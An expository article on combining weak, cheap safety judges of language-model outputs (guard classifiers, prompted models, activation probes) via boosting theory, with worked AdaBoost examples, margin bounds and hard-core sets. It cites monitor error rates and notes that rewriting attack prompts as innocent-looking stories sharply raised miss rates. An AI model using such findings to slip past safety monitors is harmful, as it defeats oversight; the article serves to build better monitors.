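# Boosting weak judges into a detector of unsafe model outputs, and the edge required when there are many categories

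## Weak judges of model outputs and the idea of boosting

Boosting is a machine learning technique that combines many classifiers, each only a little more accurate than guessing, into a single accurate one. Computer scientists worked out its theory around 1990, and engineers have since used it for tasks such as finding faces in photographs. Overseeing AI systems poses a similar problem. A company that runs a large language model wants to know whether each output is safe under a written policy. People cannot read all the outputs, so developers rely on automatic graders. Here, a judge is any grader of model outputs that is cheap to run but imperfect.

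A developer usually has several judges available and good reason to distrust each of them. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, ran seven safety judges over 563,216 pairs of a prompt and a model's answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the seven together scored 0.23, and one pair scored 0.03. The developer wants one reliable verdict per output, and boosting looks like a way to get it from such a pool.

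### Three kinds of judge

A fine-tuned classifier is a general language model that its developer has trained further on labelled examples so that it returns a label. Many of these classifiers are called guard models. Jeon and colleagues trained two small ones, with 150 million and 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and tested them on 42,899 answers from four frontier models to prompts absent from the training data. The larger one missed 14.6% of the unsafe answers and flagged 13.4% of all answers. The smaller one missed 42.2% of the unsafe answers. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, missed 65.8%, so size alone does little to reduce misses here. On a machine that rents for $22.03 an hour, the 400-million-parameter classifier graded about 101 answers a second and Llama Guard 4 about 1.3, which comes to roughly $60 and $4,700 per million answers.

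Other guards score better on standard benchmarks, which usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags). *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with an average F1 of 82.7% on harmful responses, against 84.1% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, and a worst-case delay of 73 milliseconds against 486. But averages can hide large differences between benchmarks. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the base version of a 0.8-billion-parameter guard scores 91.6% on one benchmark of harmful responses and 58.9% on another. Three of the paper's benchmarks label both prompts and responses, and the responses are harder to grade on all three.

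A prompted language model needs no further training. The developer gives a general-purpose model the policy and the output and asks for a verdict. The quality of the verdict depends on the model and the wording of the request. In the test by Jeon and colleagues, a judge built on Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 0.6% of the unsafe answers but flagged a quarter of all answers. Another, which ran the instructions of the SORRY-Bench benchmark on GPT-4o mini, missed 11.2% of the unsafe answers and flagged 7.3% of all answers.

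A stronger model can agree very closely with people. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, measured a chance-corrected agreement of 0.95 between Claude Sonnet 5 and human labels on conversations with AI companions. But checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

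An activation probe avoids most of that computation by reusing what the monitored model has already computed. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and returns a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe (essentially one weighted sum) on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or a piece of one). A separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

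The most recent accuracy figure for a probe comes from Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on the activations of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, and set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test sessions, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose model prompted to do the same job, caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor cut the service's output by 0.6%.

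That result covers only one hazard, and the probe had learned from about a million labelled passages from the same sources as the test. On isolated requests, as opposed to long sessions, the prompted models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. Kramár and colleagues also found mixed results when they graded requests for help with cyberattacks, which are inputs to a model and so only a rough guide to outputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a prompted judge, and the probe they selected each missed 8.58% of short attack prompts, and the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. When the researchers had another model rewrite the attacks as innocent-looking stories, Gemini missed 21% and the probe missed 42%.

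So decent judges are available at almost any price, but average accuracy is a poor guide to how a judge will do on a particular set of outputs. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of four fine-tuned judges with 6,642 human labels on the answers of models under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. The researchers had kept only answers that a different judge had flagged as harmful. These are hard cases, so the result is a poor estimate of everyday accuracy, but they are also the cases where a developer would want a second judge to help.

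Different kinds of judges can also make the same mistake. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested guards and probes that check text against written regulations. Deleting the regulation, or swapping it for a different one, did not change detection accuracy for any of them. The detectors were responding to general signs of wrongdoing in the scenario, so pooling five of them would not correct the mistake.

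### Labels, error rates and edge

A label is one of the answers a judge can give, and K is the number of labels, including "safe". If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", K is 2. Measuring errors also requires a reference label for each output, which may come from a person or from a slower, more careful process. The counts below are for the 400-million-parameter classifier of Jeon and colleagues, rescaled to 10,000 outputs. They are calculated from its published precision, recall and share of answers flagged.

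| | Judge flags as unsafe | Judge passes as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs | 409 | 70 | 479 |
| Safe outputs | 935 | 8,586 | 9,521 |
| Total | 1,344 | 8,656 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge misses (70 out of 479, or 14.6%). The false positive rate is the share of safe outputs that it flags (935 out of 9,521, or 9.8%). The base rate is the share of all outputs that are unsafe, about 4.8%. Jeon and colleagues took their reference labels from the benchmarks' prompts and did not label the models' answers separately. A model can respond safely to a dangerous prompt, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the reference labels. The table is therefore more useful for showing the arithmetic than for measuring this classifier.

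Most judges return a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe outputs but also causes more false alarms. On the compliance data of Sadhu and colleagues, resetting Qwen3Guard's threshold with ten labelled pairs raised its F1 from 0.158 at the built-in threshold to 0.804, without any change to the model.

Chance is the accuracy of a uniform random guess, which is 1/2 when K is 2. The edge, written γ, is how far a judge's accuracy exceeds chance, so that

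accuracy = 1/2 + γ.

The classifier in the table labels 8,995 of the 10,000 outputs correctly, so its accuracy is about 90% and its edge is about 0.40. A judge that labels every output safe would never catch an unsafe one, but it would be right on 9,521 outputs and have a higher edge of 0.45.

This absurdity can be resolved because an edge depends on how the outputs are weighted as well as on the judge. So far every output has counted equally. Suppose instead that the unsafe outputs share half of the total weight and the safe ones share the other half. The real classifier's accuracy then becomes 87.8%, for an edge of 0.38, while the sham judge's accuracy drops to 50%, for an edge of zero. A judge's weighted error, written ε, is the share of weight on which it is wrong, and with two labels ε = 1/2 − γ. A reweighting of the outputs is any assignment of non-negative weights that sum to one,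 and boosting theory relies heavily on the freedom to choose it.

Some judges also name the kind of harm. Liao and colleagues trained a guard that either passes a companion's reply as safe or assigns it to one of 13 categories, such as manipulation or self-harm. For that guard K is 14. Chance falls to 1/14, about 7%, and the definition of the edge changes to match:

accuracy = 1/K + γ.

A judge with 14 labels that is right on only 12% of outputs thus has an edge of about 0.05, the same as a two-label judge that is right on 55%.

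### Where boosting came from

In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether every problem that has a weak learner also has a strong one. A weak learner is a procedure that takes labelled examples, weighted in any way, and returns a classifier that does slightly better than chance under those weights. A strong learner can bring the error as close to zero as one likes, given enough examples. Some problems could plausibly have allowed 51% accuracy and no better.

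Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that a weak learner is always enough. His construction uses three classifiers. He trains the first on the original examples. For the second he reweights the examples so that the first classifier is right on exactly half of the weight; the first is then no better than a coin on them, and any edge the second achieves has to come from something new. He trains the third only on examples where the first two disagree, and lets the three vote. If each classifier has an error of at most ε on its own set of examples, the majority has an error of at most

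3ε² − 2ε³

on the original ones. An error of 0.40 shrinks to 0.352. Replacing each of the three classifiers with a majority of three brings it down to 0.284, and further nesting takes it as near zero as one likes.

The formula also gives the error of a majority vote of three judges who each err at rate ε and whose mistakes are independent. Real classifiers seldom make independent mistakes, and Schapire's proof does not assume that they do. It relies instead on the choice of training examples, which makes the theory attractive to anyone with a pool of judges whose faults overlap.

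The nested construction was more useful as a proof than as a program. Yoav Freund and Schapire made boosting practical with AdaBoost, which trains classifiers one after another, gives more weight to the examples that the latest one got wrong, and combines their predictions by a weighted vote. Unlike the earlier algorithms, it adapts to whatever edge each classifier has. The work won them the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science.

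Developers of AI systems already combine judges without boosting. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of a probe and a fine-tuned classifier, and the pair let through fewer attacks than either judge alone at the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. In the version they ran on production traffic, they weighted the two scores at 0.55 and 0.45. A hand-made average like this can work well, but it comes with no guarantee and no method for choosing additional judges.

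Boosting has both for weak learners, but the guarantee may not transfer to judges. The theorem assumes that the labels are correct and that a procedure can produce a new classifier for any weights on the examples. A developer more often has a fixed set of judges and reference labels of uneven quality. When K exceeds 2 and the judges must name a hazard category, chance accuracy is lower and easier to beat, but it is unclear whether beating it slightly is still enough for boosting to work.

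## How AdaBoost combines binary judges

AdaBoost needs a set of outputs with reference labels and a way to get a judge for any weighting of those outputs. A developer might train a new probe on the weighted outputs each time, or choose the judge with the lowest weighted error from a fixed pool. The labels are +1 for "unsafe" and −1 for "safe". If y is the reference label of output x and h(x) is a judge's verdict, the product y·h(x) is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong.

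### One round of the algorithm

Each of the n outputs starts with weight 1/n. A round then has four steps:

1. Obtain a judge h using the current weights.
2. Add up the weights of the outputs that h gets wrong. The total is its weighted error ε.
3. Give h the vote α = ½ ln((1−ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each output that h got wrong by e^α, and the weight of each output it got right by e^−α. Then divide every weight by their new total, Z, so that they again sum to one.

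After T rounds, the combined score of an output is

f(x) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … + α_T h_T(x),

and the final verdict is the sign of f(x).

A judge with a weighted error of 0.4 gets a vote of 0.20, and one with an error of 0.1 gets 1.10. The vote is zero at an error of 1/2. Above 1/2 it is negative, so AdaBoost counts the opposite of the judge's verdict. An error of zero would give an infinite vote, which makes sense on the labelled outputs, since that judge alone gets them all right.

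Step 4 gives the judge's mistakes exactly half of the new weight. Before the division by Z, the outputs that the judge got wrong weigh εe^α in total and the ones it got right weigh (1−ε)e^−α. With the vote from step 3, both equal √(ε(1−ε)). Schapire's 1990 construction does the same for its first classifier's mistakes, and AdaBoost does it every round.

### Ten outputs and three judges

Suppose a developer has ten labelled outputs and three judges, A, B and C. Judge A is wrong on outputs 1 to 3, B on outputs 4 to 6, and C on outputs 7 to 9. All three are right on output 10. Each judge is 70% accurate.

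In round 1, each output has weight 1/10, so A's weighted error is 3/10 and its vote is ½ ln(7/3), or about 0.42. AdaBoost then gives half of the total weight to A's three mistakes, or 1/6 each, and the other half to the other seven outputs, or 1/14 each.

In round 2, B's mistakes are all on outputs whose weights fell in round 1. Its weighted error is 3/14 and its vote is ½ ln(11/3), about 0.65. The weights on B's mistakes then rise to 1/6 each, those on A's mistakes fall to 7/66, and those on the remaining four outputs fall to 1/22.

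In round 3, C's mistakes weigh 1/22 each. Its weighted error is 3/22, and its vote is ½ ln(19/3), about 0.92.

| Outputs | Judge in error | Weight of each in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Votes for the right label minus votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | 1/10 | 1/6 | 7/66 | 1.15 |
| 4–6 | B | 1/10 | 1/14 | 1/6 | 0.70 |
| 7–9 | C | 1/10 | 1/14 | 1/22 | 0.15 |
| 10 | none | 1/10 | 1/14 | 1/22 | 2.00 |

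The last column is positive in every row, so all ten verdicts are correct. Any two judges outvote the third. The margin is smallest when A and B disagree with C, because their combined weight is 1.07 and C's is 0.92.

C's vote is more than twice A's, although the two are equally accurate on the original outputs, because C was added last, when its mistakes had already lost weight. If the developer keeps adding the judge with the lowest weighted error, they will pick A, B and C again in the same order, and the judges' total votes will become more equal.

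### A bound on the training error

The training error is the share of labelled outputs on which the final vote is wrong. Freund and Schapire first proved a simple bound on this error for AdaBoost. Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, derives the bound from the quantity Z in step 4.

Each round multiplies an output's weight by exp(−αₜ·y·hₜ(x)) and divides it by Zₜ. After T rounds, an output that started at 1/n therefore has the weight

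exp(−y·f(x)) / (n·Z₁Z₂…Z_T).

These weights sum to one, so the average of exp(−y·f(x)) over the n outputs must equal the product of the Zs. When the final vote is wrong on an output, y·f(x) is zero or negative and exp(−y·f(x)) is at least 1. On every other output the exponential is still positive. So the average is at least as large as the share of mistakes:

training error ≤ Z₁Z₂…Z_T.

The next step is to make each Z small. From step 4,

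Z = (1−ε)e^−α + εe^α.

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = ½ ln((1−ε)/ε), which is where the vote formula comes from. With that α, Z equals 2√(ε(1−ε)). Substituting ε = 1/2 − γ turns this into √(1−4γ²), and since 1−x is never more than e^−x, this is at most exp(−2γ²). Over all rounds,

training error ≤ ∏ 2√(εₜ(1−εₜ)) ≤ exp(−2 Σ γₜ²).

The ten-output example has Zs of about 0.917, 0.821 and 0.686. Their product is about 0.52, so the bound allows an error of up to 52% after three rounds, although the true error is 0. The exponential form is looser, at 0.60. The slack comes from outputs 7 to 9. They are on the right side of the vote by only 0.15, so each contributes 0.86 to the average, almost as much as a mistake would.

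The bound becomes useful with more rounds. An error rate on ten outputs is a multiple of 1/10, so a bound below 1/10 guarantees no errors. Cycling through A, B and C brings the bound below 1/10 in the tenth round.

With 1,000 outputs the bound must fall below 1/1,000. If every judge has an edge of 0.1 on the current weights, the exponential form requires

exp(−2 × 0.1² × T) < 1/1,000,

so T must exceed ln(1,000)/0.02, or about 345.4. After 346 rounds the vote makes no training errors. (The sharper product form needs only 339.) The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of outputs, so a million outputs would need only twice as many. It depends much more on the edge, and halving the edge to 0.05 roughly quadruples the rounds.

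Like Schapire's 1990 proof, the derivation does not require the judges' mistakes to be independent. But it assumes that some judge still has an edge of 0.1 in round 346, after 345 rounds of adding weight to the outputs that earlier judges got wrong. If all the judges in a pool fail on the same outputs, the pool cannot contain such a judge.

### Why the vote can hold up on new outputs

A vote that makes no mistakes on labelled outputs could still be overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the training data. Freund and Schapire's first bound on the error for new examples included a term that grows with the number of rounds, so it predicted that long runs would overfit.

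That sometimes happens, but often it does not. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) boosted decision trees on a dataset of letter images. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the combined vote made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. They kept adding trees, and by round 1,000 the test error had dropped to 3.1%, even though the training error was already zero.

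They explained the result with the margin, which is the share of the vote weight behind the right label minus the largest share behind any wrong one. With two labels, it is y·f(x) divided by the sum of the votes (all positive here). It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the verdict is right. In the ten-output example, the margins after three rounds are about 0.58 for outputs 1 to 3, 0.35 for 4 to 6, 0.08 for 7 to 9, and 1 for output 10. On the letter data, the extra rounds raised the small margins. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did.

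A wide margin matters because a much simpler rule could then replace the full vote. Suppose a committee of N judges is drawn at random, with each judge's chance of selection equal to its share of the vote, and the members vote equally. If the full vote has a margin of θ on some output, the chance that the committee's margin falls below θ/2 is at most exp(−Nθ²/8). For a margin of 0.5 and a committee of 200, this bound is about 0.2%. So when the margin is wide, a small committee nearly always reaches the same verdict as the full vote, however many rounds went into the full vote. The number of possible committees of a given size is also limited, so one is unlikely to do well on many labelled outputs by luck.

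The resulting bound holds for every threshold θ at once. With high probability, the error on new examples is at most the share of training examples with a margin of θ or less, plus a term of order

√(d/(nθ²)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension of the judges, a standard measure of how flexible they are: the largest number of examples that they could label in every possible way. The number of rounds does not appear. Schapire and colleagues also proved that AdaBoost produces the margins that the bound needs. If every weighted error is at most 1/2 − γ, the share of training examples with a margin of θ or less shrinks exponentially with the rounds, for any θ below γ.

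The theory has become sharper since then. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, shows that after ln(n)/γ² rounds every training margin exceeds γ/2, and that AdaBoost's error on new examples is then of order

d·ln(nγ²/d)/(nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n,

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. An earlier lower bound matches this over a wide range of values, so better analysis can improve only the constants. The best possible boosting method avoids the logarithm in the first term. According to *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025), a majority vote of three large-margin classifiers achieves the optimal expected error.

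This formula gives a much weaker guarantee than the training bound in the 1,000-output case. With an edge of 0.1, every training margin exceeds 0.05 after 691 rounds, but nγ² is only 10. Even for the simplest judges, with d equal to 1, the first term is about 0.23 before it is multiplied by an unspecified constant. With 100,000 labelled outputs and d equal to 10, it would be about 0.05. Weak judges can therefore fit a small labelled set perfectly even when the set is too small to guarantee that the fit will carry over to new outputs.

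The guarantee also depends on where the judges come from. If a developer retrains a large classifier on the same labelled outputs in every round, d is very large and the formula gives no useful guarantee. The guarantee is better for judges that existed before anyone collected the labels. Schapire and colleagues have a version of their bound for a finite pool that replaces d with the logarithm of the pool's size, which is about 1.9 for seven judges. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) gives the first version for finite pools that is tight up to constants as the quantities grow. Extra rounds don't increase this logarithm, since they only adjust the weights of the same seven judges.

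For seven judges, 10,000 labelled outputs and a margin threshold of 0.25, however, the 1998 inequality adds about 26 percentage points to the share of outputs below the threshold, at 99% confidence. The researchers who derived it said it was too loose for practical predictions. A developer would learn more by testing the finished vote on 2,000 fresh labelled outputs, which would give its error to within about two percentage points.

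The statistician Leo Breiman raised a more basic objection to the margin explanation. His variant of AdaBoost, arc-gv, makes the minimum margin as large as possible. It produced higher margins than AdaBoost but usually did worse on test data. Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the comparison on five datasets, using 16-leaf decision trees and 500 rounds of boosting. Arc-gv had the higher minimum margin and the higher test error on all five. The widest gap in test error was on a dataset with only 36 test examples per trial, where arc-gv had a test error of 7.69% and a minimum margin of 0.97, compared with 3.46% and 0.77 for AdaBoost.

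Reyzin and Schapire found that arc-gv had been choosing deeper trees. Deeper trees overfit more easily, even with the same number of leaves, so arc-gv had achieved its margins by using more flexible classifiers. They then switched to decision stumps, which make a single test and so gave arc-gv little room to do this. Arc-gv now had a higher smallest margin than AdaBoost on only three of the five datasets, and its average margin was far lower on all of them (0.05 against 0.20 in one case). Both results fit the 1998 bound, which depends on the flexibility of the classifiers and on the whole spread of margins. But they mean that a developer can't rank two combinations of judges by their smallest margin alone.

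AdaBoost does not reliably maximise that margin. Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2004) proved in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost* that the algorithm's weights can settle into a repeating cycle and that the final vote can fall short of the largest possible margin.

All of these bounds assume that the labelled outputs and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source, so they cover future outputs only if those resemble the labelled ones. An error here means a disagreement with the reference label, even when that label is wrong.

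### Comparison with equal votes

The ten-output example illustrates the algorithm well, but it does not show an advantage over equal votes. If A, B and C get one vote each, the majority is also right on all ten outputs, and the smallest margin is 1/3. AdaBoost's smallest margin is only 0.08 after three rounds and about 0.22 after six, and it approaches 1/3 as the rounds continue. Unequal votes do not help when judges are equally accurate and their mistakes do not overlap.

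Equal voting can fail when the pool contains copies of a judge. Suppose the developer adds two more judges that always agree with A. A and its copies now have three of the five votes, so the majority gets outputs 1 to 3 wrong. AdaBoost avoids this problem because, right after it selects A, each copy has a weighted error of exactly 1/2 and would get a vote of zero. If A's verdicts are useful again in a later round, giving the vote to A or to a copy has the same effect.

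Unequal accuracy is another problem. Take three judges with independent errors and accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. Their equal-weight majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the best judge alone. A common remedy is to weight each judge by the log-odds of its accuracy p, ln(p/(1−p)). *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) uses this rule as a baseline for combining the answers of language models. In this example, the rule gives the first judge a weight of 2.20 and the other two 0.41 each, so the combined verdict always matches the first judge's.

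AdaBoost's vote is half the same expression, and the factor of a half never changes a verdict. The important difference is that AdaBoost measures each judge's accuracy under the current weights, which already take the earlier judges into account. The log-odds rule uses accuracy on the original outputs, so it would give A and both of its copies full votes.

Any such weighting depends on having enough labels. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 judges, a mix of reward models and prompted models, to pick the correct answer from several candidates. Weights fitted with all the labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. They did not test AdaBoost, but it also sets each judge's vote from accuracy estimated on labelled data.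 On ten labelled outputs, a judge that gets six right would get a first-round vote of 0.20 and one that gets eight right would get 0.69, so two lucky outputs could more than triple a judge's vote.

Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), who worked with about ten labels per task in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, describe the choice between an equal vote and fitted weights similarly. An equal vote is the conservative option, although bad judges can cancel out good ones. Fitted weights can perform better, but they vary a lot depending on which examples were labeled.

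### Comparison with logistic regression

Logistic regression is the standard statistical way to fit such weights. It adds a constant to a weighted sum of the judges' scores and converts the total into a probability that the output is unsafe. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000) showed in *Additive Logistic Regression* that boosting is closely related to this method. AdaBoost in effect minimises the sum of exp(−y·f(x)) over the labelled outputs, adjusting one vote at a time. Logistic regression can be written as minimising the sum of ln(1 + exp(−2y·f(x))), usually adjusting all the weights together. With unlimited data and no restriction on f, both have the same solution, half the log-odds that the output is unsafe.

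AdaBoost's score f also converts into a probability, e^f/(e^f + e^−f). When A and B outvote C in the ten-output example, f is 0.15 in favour of the winning label, which gives that label a probability of about 57%. When all three agree, the probability is about 98%. These figures come from only ten outputs, so they aren't reliable, but they do distinguish a narrow vote from a unanimous one.

The two methods differ most in how they treat outputs that the vote gets badly wrong. In AdaBoost, an output's weight is proportional to exp(−y·f(x)). Schapire notes that a small change, setting the weight in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))) instead, makes the algorithm minimise the logistic loss. When the vote is wrong by 3, so that y·f(x) = −3, the two expressions give about 20 and 0.95. When it is wrong by 6, they give about 403 and 1.00. The logistic weights level off but AdaBoost's keep growing,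 which is a risk if an output counts as a mistake only because its label is wrong.

For a fixed pool of judges that return scores, logistic regression is the more natural choice. It uses the difference between a score of 0.51 and one of 0.99, which a binary verdict discards, and its constant term lets the developer shift the threshold. AdaBoost also has a version for scores, but the vote no longer has the simple formula above. If some weighted vote classifies the data perfectly, as with the ten outputs, logistic regression has no finite best weights, because doubling every weight always reduces the loss. Software normally prevents this by penalizing large weights.

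AdaBoost is more useful when it can search for new judges as it runs. *Explaining AdaBoost*, a review chapter, describes an artificial test with 1,000 training examples, each a list of 10,000 random values of +1 or −1. The correct label was the majority of three particular values, and each available classifier output one value or its opposite. AdaBoost picked the classifier with the lowest weighted error in each round, and after three rounds it made no errors on new examples. Gradient descent, which adjusted the votes of all the classifiers together to minimise the same exponential loss, never got its test error much below 40%.

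## The edge must hold on every reweighting of the outputs

Boosting requires that, for every reweighting of the labelled outputs, the pool contain a judge whose accuracy under those weights is at least 1/2 + γ. A developer who measures each judge's average accuracy checks only the case where all outputs have equal weight. A judge that is right on 70% of outputs therefore beats chance in that case, but this is not enough to show that the pool meets the requirement under other weights.

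A small change to the ten-output example shows why the edge must hold on every reweighting. Judges A, B and C each made three mistakes there, all on different outputs. Suppose instead that all three are wrong on outputs 1 to 3 and right on the other seven. Each is still 70% accurate, with an average edge of 0.2.

AdaBoost picks A first, as before, and then gives half of the total weight to outputs 1 to 3. But B and C are wrong on the same three outputs, so in round 2 every judge has a weighted error of exactly 1/2 and gets a vote of zero. The weights don't change, so every later round is the same. The combined verdict is therefore A's, which is wrong on 30% of the outputs. The original pool got all ten right with judges of the same average accuracy.

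### When a perfect vote exists

A theorem from game theory distinguishes the pools that get stuck from those that don't. AdaBoost allows negative votes, so the pool here includes the opposite of every judge.

Imagine a game with two players. One assigns weights pᵢ to the outputs, and the other chooses a judge. The score is the share of weight on which the judge is right minus the share on which it is wrong, so an edge of γ gives a score of 2γ. The second player may also divide a vote among several judges, with a share qⱼ for judge j. The score is then the weighted average of the vote's margins. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the score comes out the same whichever player has to commit first:

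min_p max_j Σᵢ pᵢ·yᵢ·hⱼ(xᵢ) = max_q min_i Σⱼ qⱼ·yᵢ·hⱼ(xᵢ).

Twice the pool's best edge on the least favourable reweighting equals the smallest margin of the best possible weighted vote. So a fixed pool has an edge of at least γ on every reweighting exactly when some weighted vote is right on every output with a margin of at least 2γ.

If a vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every output, its average margin is at least 2γ under any weights on the outputs. That average is also an average of the judges' scores under those weights, so at least one judge in the vote must score 2γ or more. The converse, that an edge under every weighting implies such a vote exists, is the hard part of von Neumann's theorem. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, showed that boosting is a way of playing this game repeatedly, and their analysis gives a simple proof of the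 theorem.

In the original ten-output example, equal votes for A, B and C have a smallest margin of 1/3. The pool must therefore have an edge of at least 1/6 on every reweighting. The worst reweighting puts a weight of 1/9 on each of outputs 1 to 9 and none on output 10, which makes every judge exactly 2/3 accurate. In the altered example, the pool has no edge under the weights after round 1, so no weighted vote can be right on all ten outputs.

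For a fixed pool of judges, then, anyone who assumes an edge on every reweighting has already assumed that a perfect vote exists. Mukherjee and Schapire (2011) make the same point in *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting*, where they describe an ideal weak-learning condition as "merely a reformulation of being boostable". If a perfect vote exists, boosting finds it at a known speed, but boosting gives no reason to expect that one exists.

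The premise fails if there is one output that every judge gets right and another that every judge gets wrong. With half of the weight on each, every judge is 50% accurate and has no edge. If the missed output is unsafe and the other is safe, every judge has passed both, so no rule that uses only the verdicts can separate them, whether it is a vote, a decision tree or a neural network. The judges' raw scores might still differ, which is another reason to keep them.

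### Hard-core sets

Large pools of real outputs will nearly always contain such a pair, and a developer may accept 99% accuracy anyway. A result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, describes what happens when boosting fails to reach such a target.

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo proved that hard-core sets exist for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates whose size is the number of gates. Suppose that every circuit of size s gets a certain yes-or-no function wrong on at least 1% of inputs, though different circuits may fail on different inputs. Then there is a fixed set of inputs, called a hard-core set, that makes up a constant share of the total and on which no smaller circuit is right more than 1/2 + γ of the time.

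The smaller circuits have size about γ²s, up to a constant. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* that this loss in size is unavoidable in general. The larger circuit corresponds to a vote among judges, and the smaller circuits correspond to the individual judges. If no vote among roughly 1/γ² judges reaches 99% accuracy, then no single judge has an edge above γ on some sizeable set of outputs.

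Klivans and Servedio (2003) showed in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* that Impagliazzo's construction is itself a boosting algorithm. The argument is by contradiction and assumes that for every large set of inputs some small circuit has an edge of γ. The algorithm starts with equal weights and takes such a circuit. It then reweights the inputs and repeats, giving full weight to inputs that the majority of circuits so far gets wrong, no weight to inputs that it gets right by a wide margin, and intermediate weight to the rest. It stops when the total weight falls below 1% of its starting value. Every input that the majority still gets wrong has full weight, so the majority is wrong on fewer than 1% of inputs. But the majority is itself a circuit of size at most s, and under the hardness assumption no such circuit is that accurate. So at some stage no small circuit had an edge of γ, and the weights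 at that stage mark out the hard-core set.

In the altered ten-output example, the three outputs that all the judges miss and any three of the others form a hard-core set. On those six, every judge is right exactly half the time. The set has twice as many outputs as there are mistakes, which *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) gives as the best possible size in the general theorem. The set has to include outputs that the judges get right, because otherwise a judge could do well on it by reversing its verdicts. The pool fails on this set because its judges can't tell the missed outputs from the others.

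Impagliazzo's weights never concentrate on a handful of inputs. Boosting algorithms with this property are called smooth, and they need an edge only on reweightings that don't concentrate the weight. Suppose that no output may carry more than 1/(δn) of the weight, where n is the number of outputs and δ is the error rate the developer will accept. The minimax theorem then implies that the pool has an edge of at least γ on all these reweightings exactly when some vote has an average margin of at least 2γ over the fraction δ of outputs where its margin is lowest. Such a vote is wrong on less than a fraction δ of all outputs. For 99% accuracy on 10,000 outputs, the cap is 1/100 per output, so two awkward outputs can no longer carry all the weight.

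Boosting can require more labels when the edge holds only on smooth reweightings. Blanc and colleagues compared the number of examples needed for 99% accuracy with the number that the weak learner needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the ratio can be as high as 1/γ² in that case, but never needs to exceed 1/γ when the edge γ holds on all reweightings. For an edge of 0.1, the ratios are about 100 and 10.

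### A fixed pool and a learner that can train new judges

Boosting a fixed pool of judges can't overcome the pool's hard-core set, however long it runs. A developer who can train a new judge on the reweighted outputs has a better chance, and the original theory of weak learners addresses this situation.

The minimax equivalence still applies when the pool is every classifier that training could produce. But the premise is now informative, because nobody can list all the classifiers with 150 million parameters and search for a perfect vote among them. A guarantee that training produces an edge on every reweighting would be a reason to believe that the vote exists.

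That guarantee must cover new outputs too. A large model can memorise the labels of a few thousand examples and so label them perfectly under any reweighting, but this doesn't show that it can judge outputs it hasn't seen. The new judge's edge counts if it also holds on fresh outputs weighted in the same way.

In the altered example, the developer needs at least two new judges, unless a single new judge is right on all ten outputs. Suppose a new judge, D, is right on outputs 1 to 3 but wrong on output 4. D must outweigh the old judges to correct the first three, and the old judges must outweigh D to keep output 4 right. No choice of votes does both. Now suppose D is wrong only on outputs 4 to 6, and a second new judge, E, is wrong only on outputs 7 to 9. Any two of A, D and E can then outvote the third. This matches the original example, so AdaBoost gets all ten right in three rounds.

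Some evidence suggests that training can find an edge on shared mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of activation probes to classify statements as true or false, then trained another classifier to find the false statements among those that both probes had accepted. On the same kind of data, this classifier ranked a false statement above a true one 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. On unfamiliar datasets, it did so 64% to 66% of the time.

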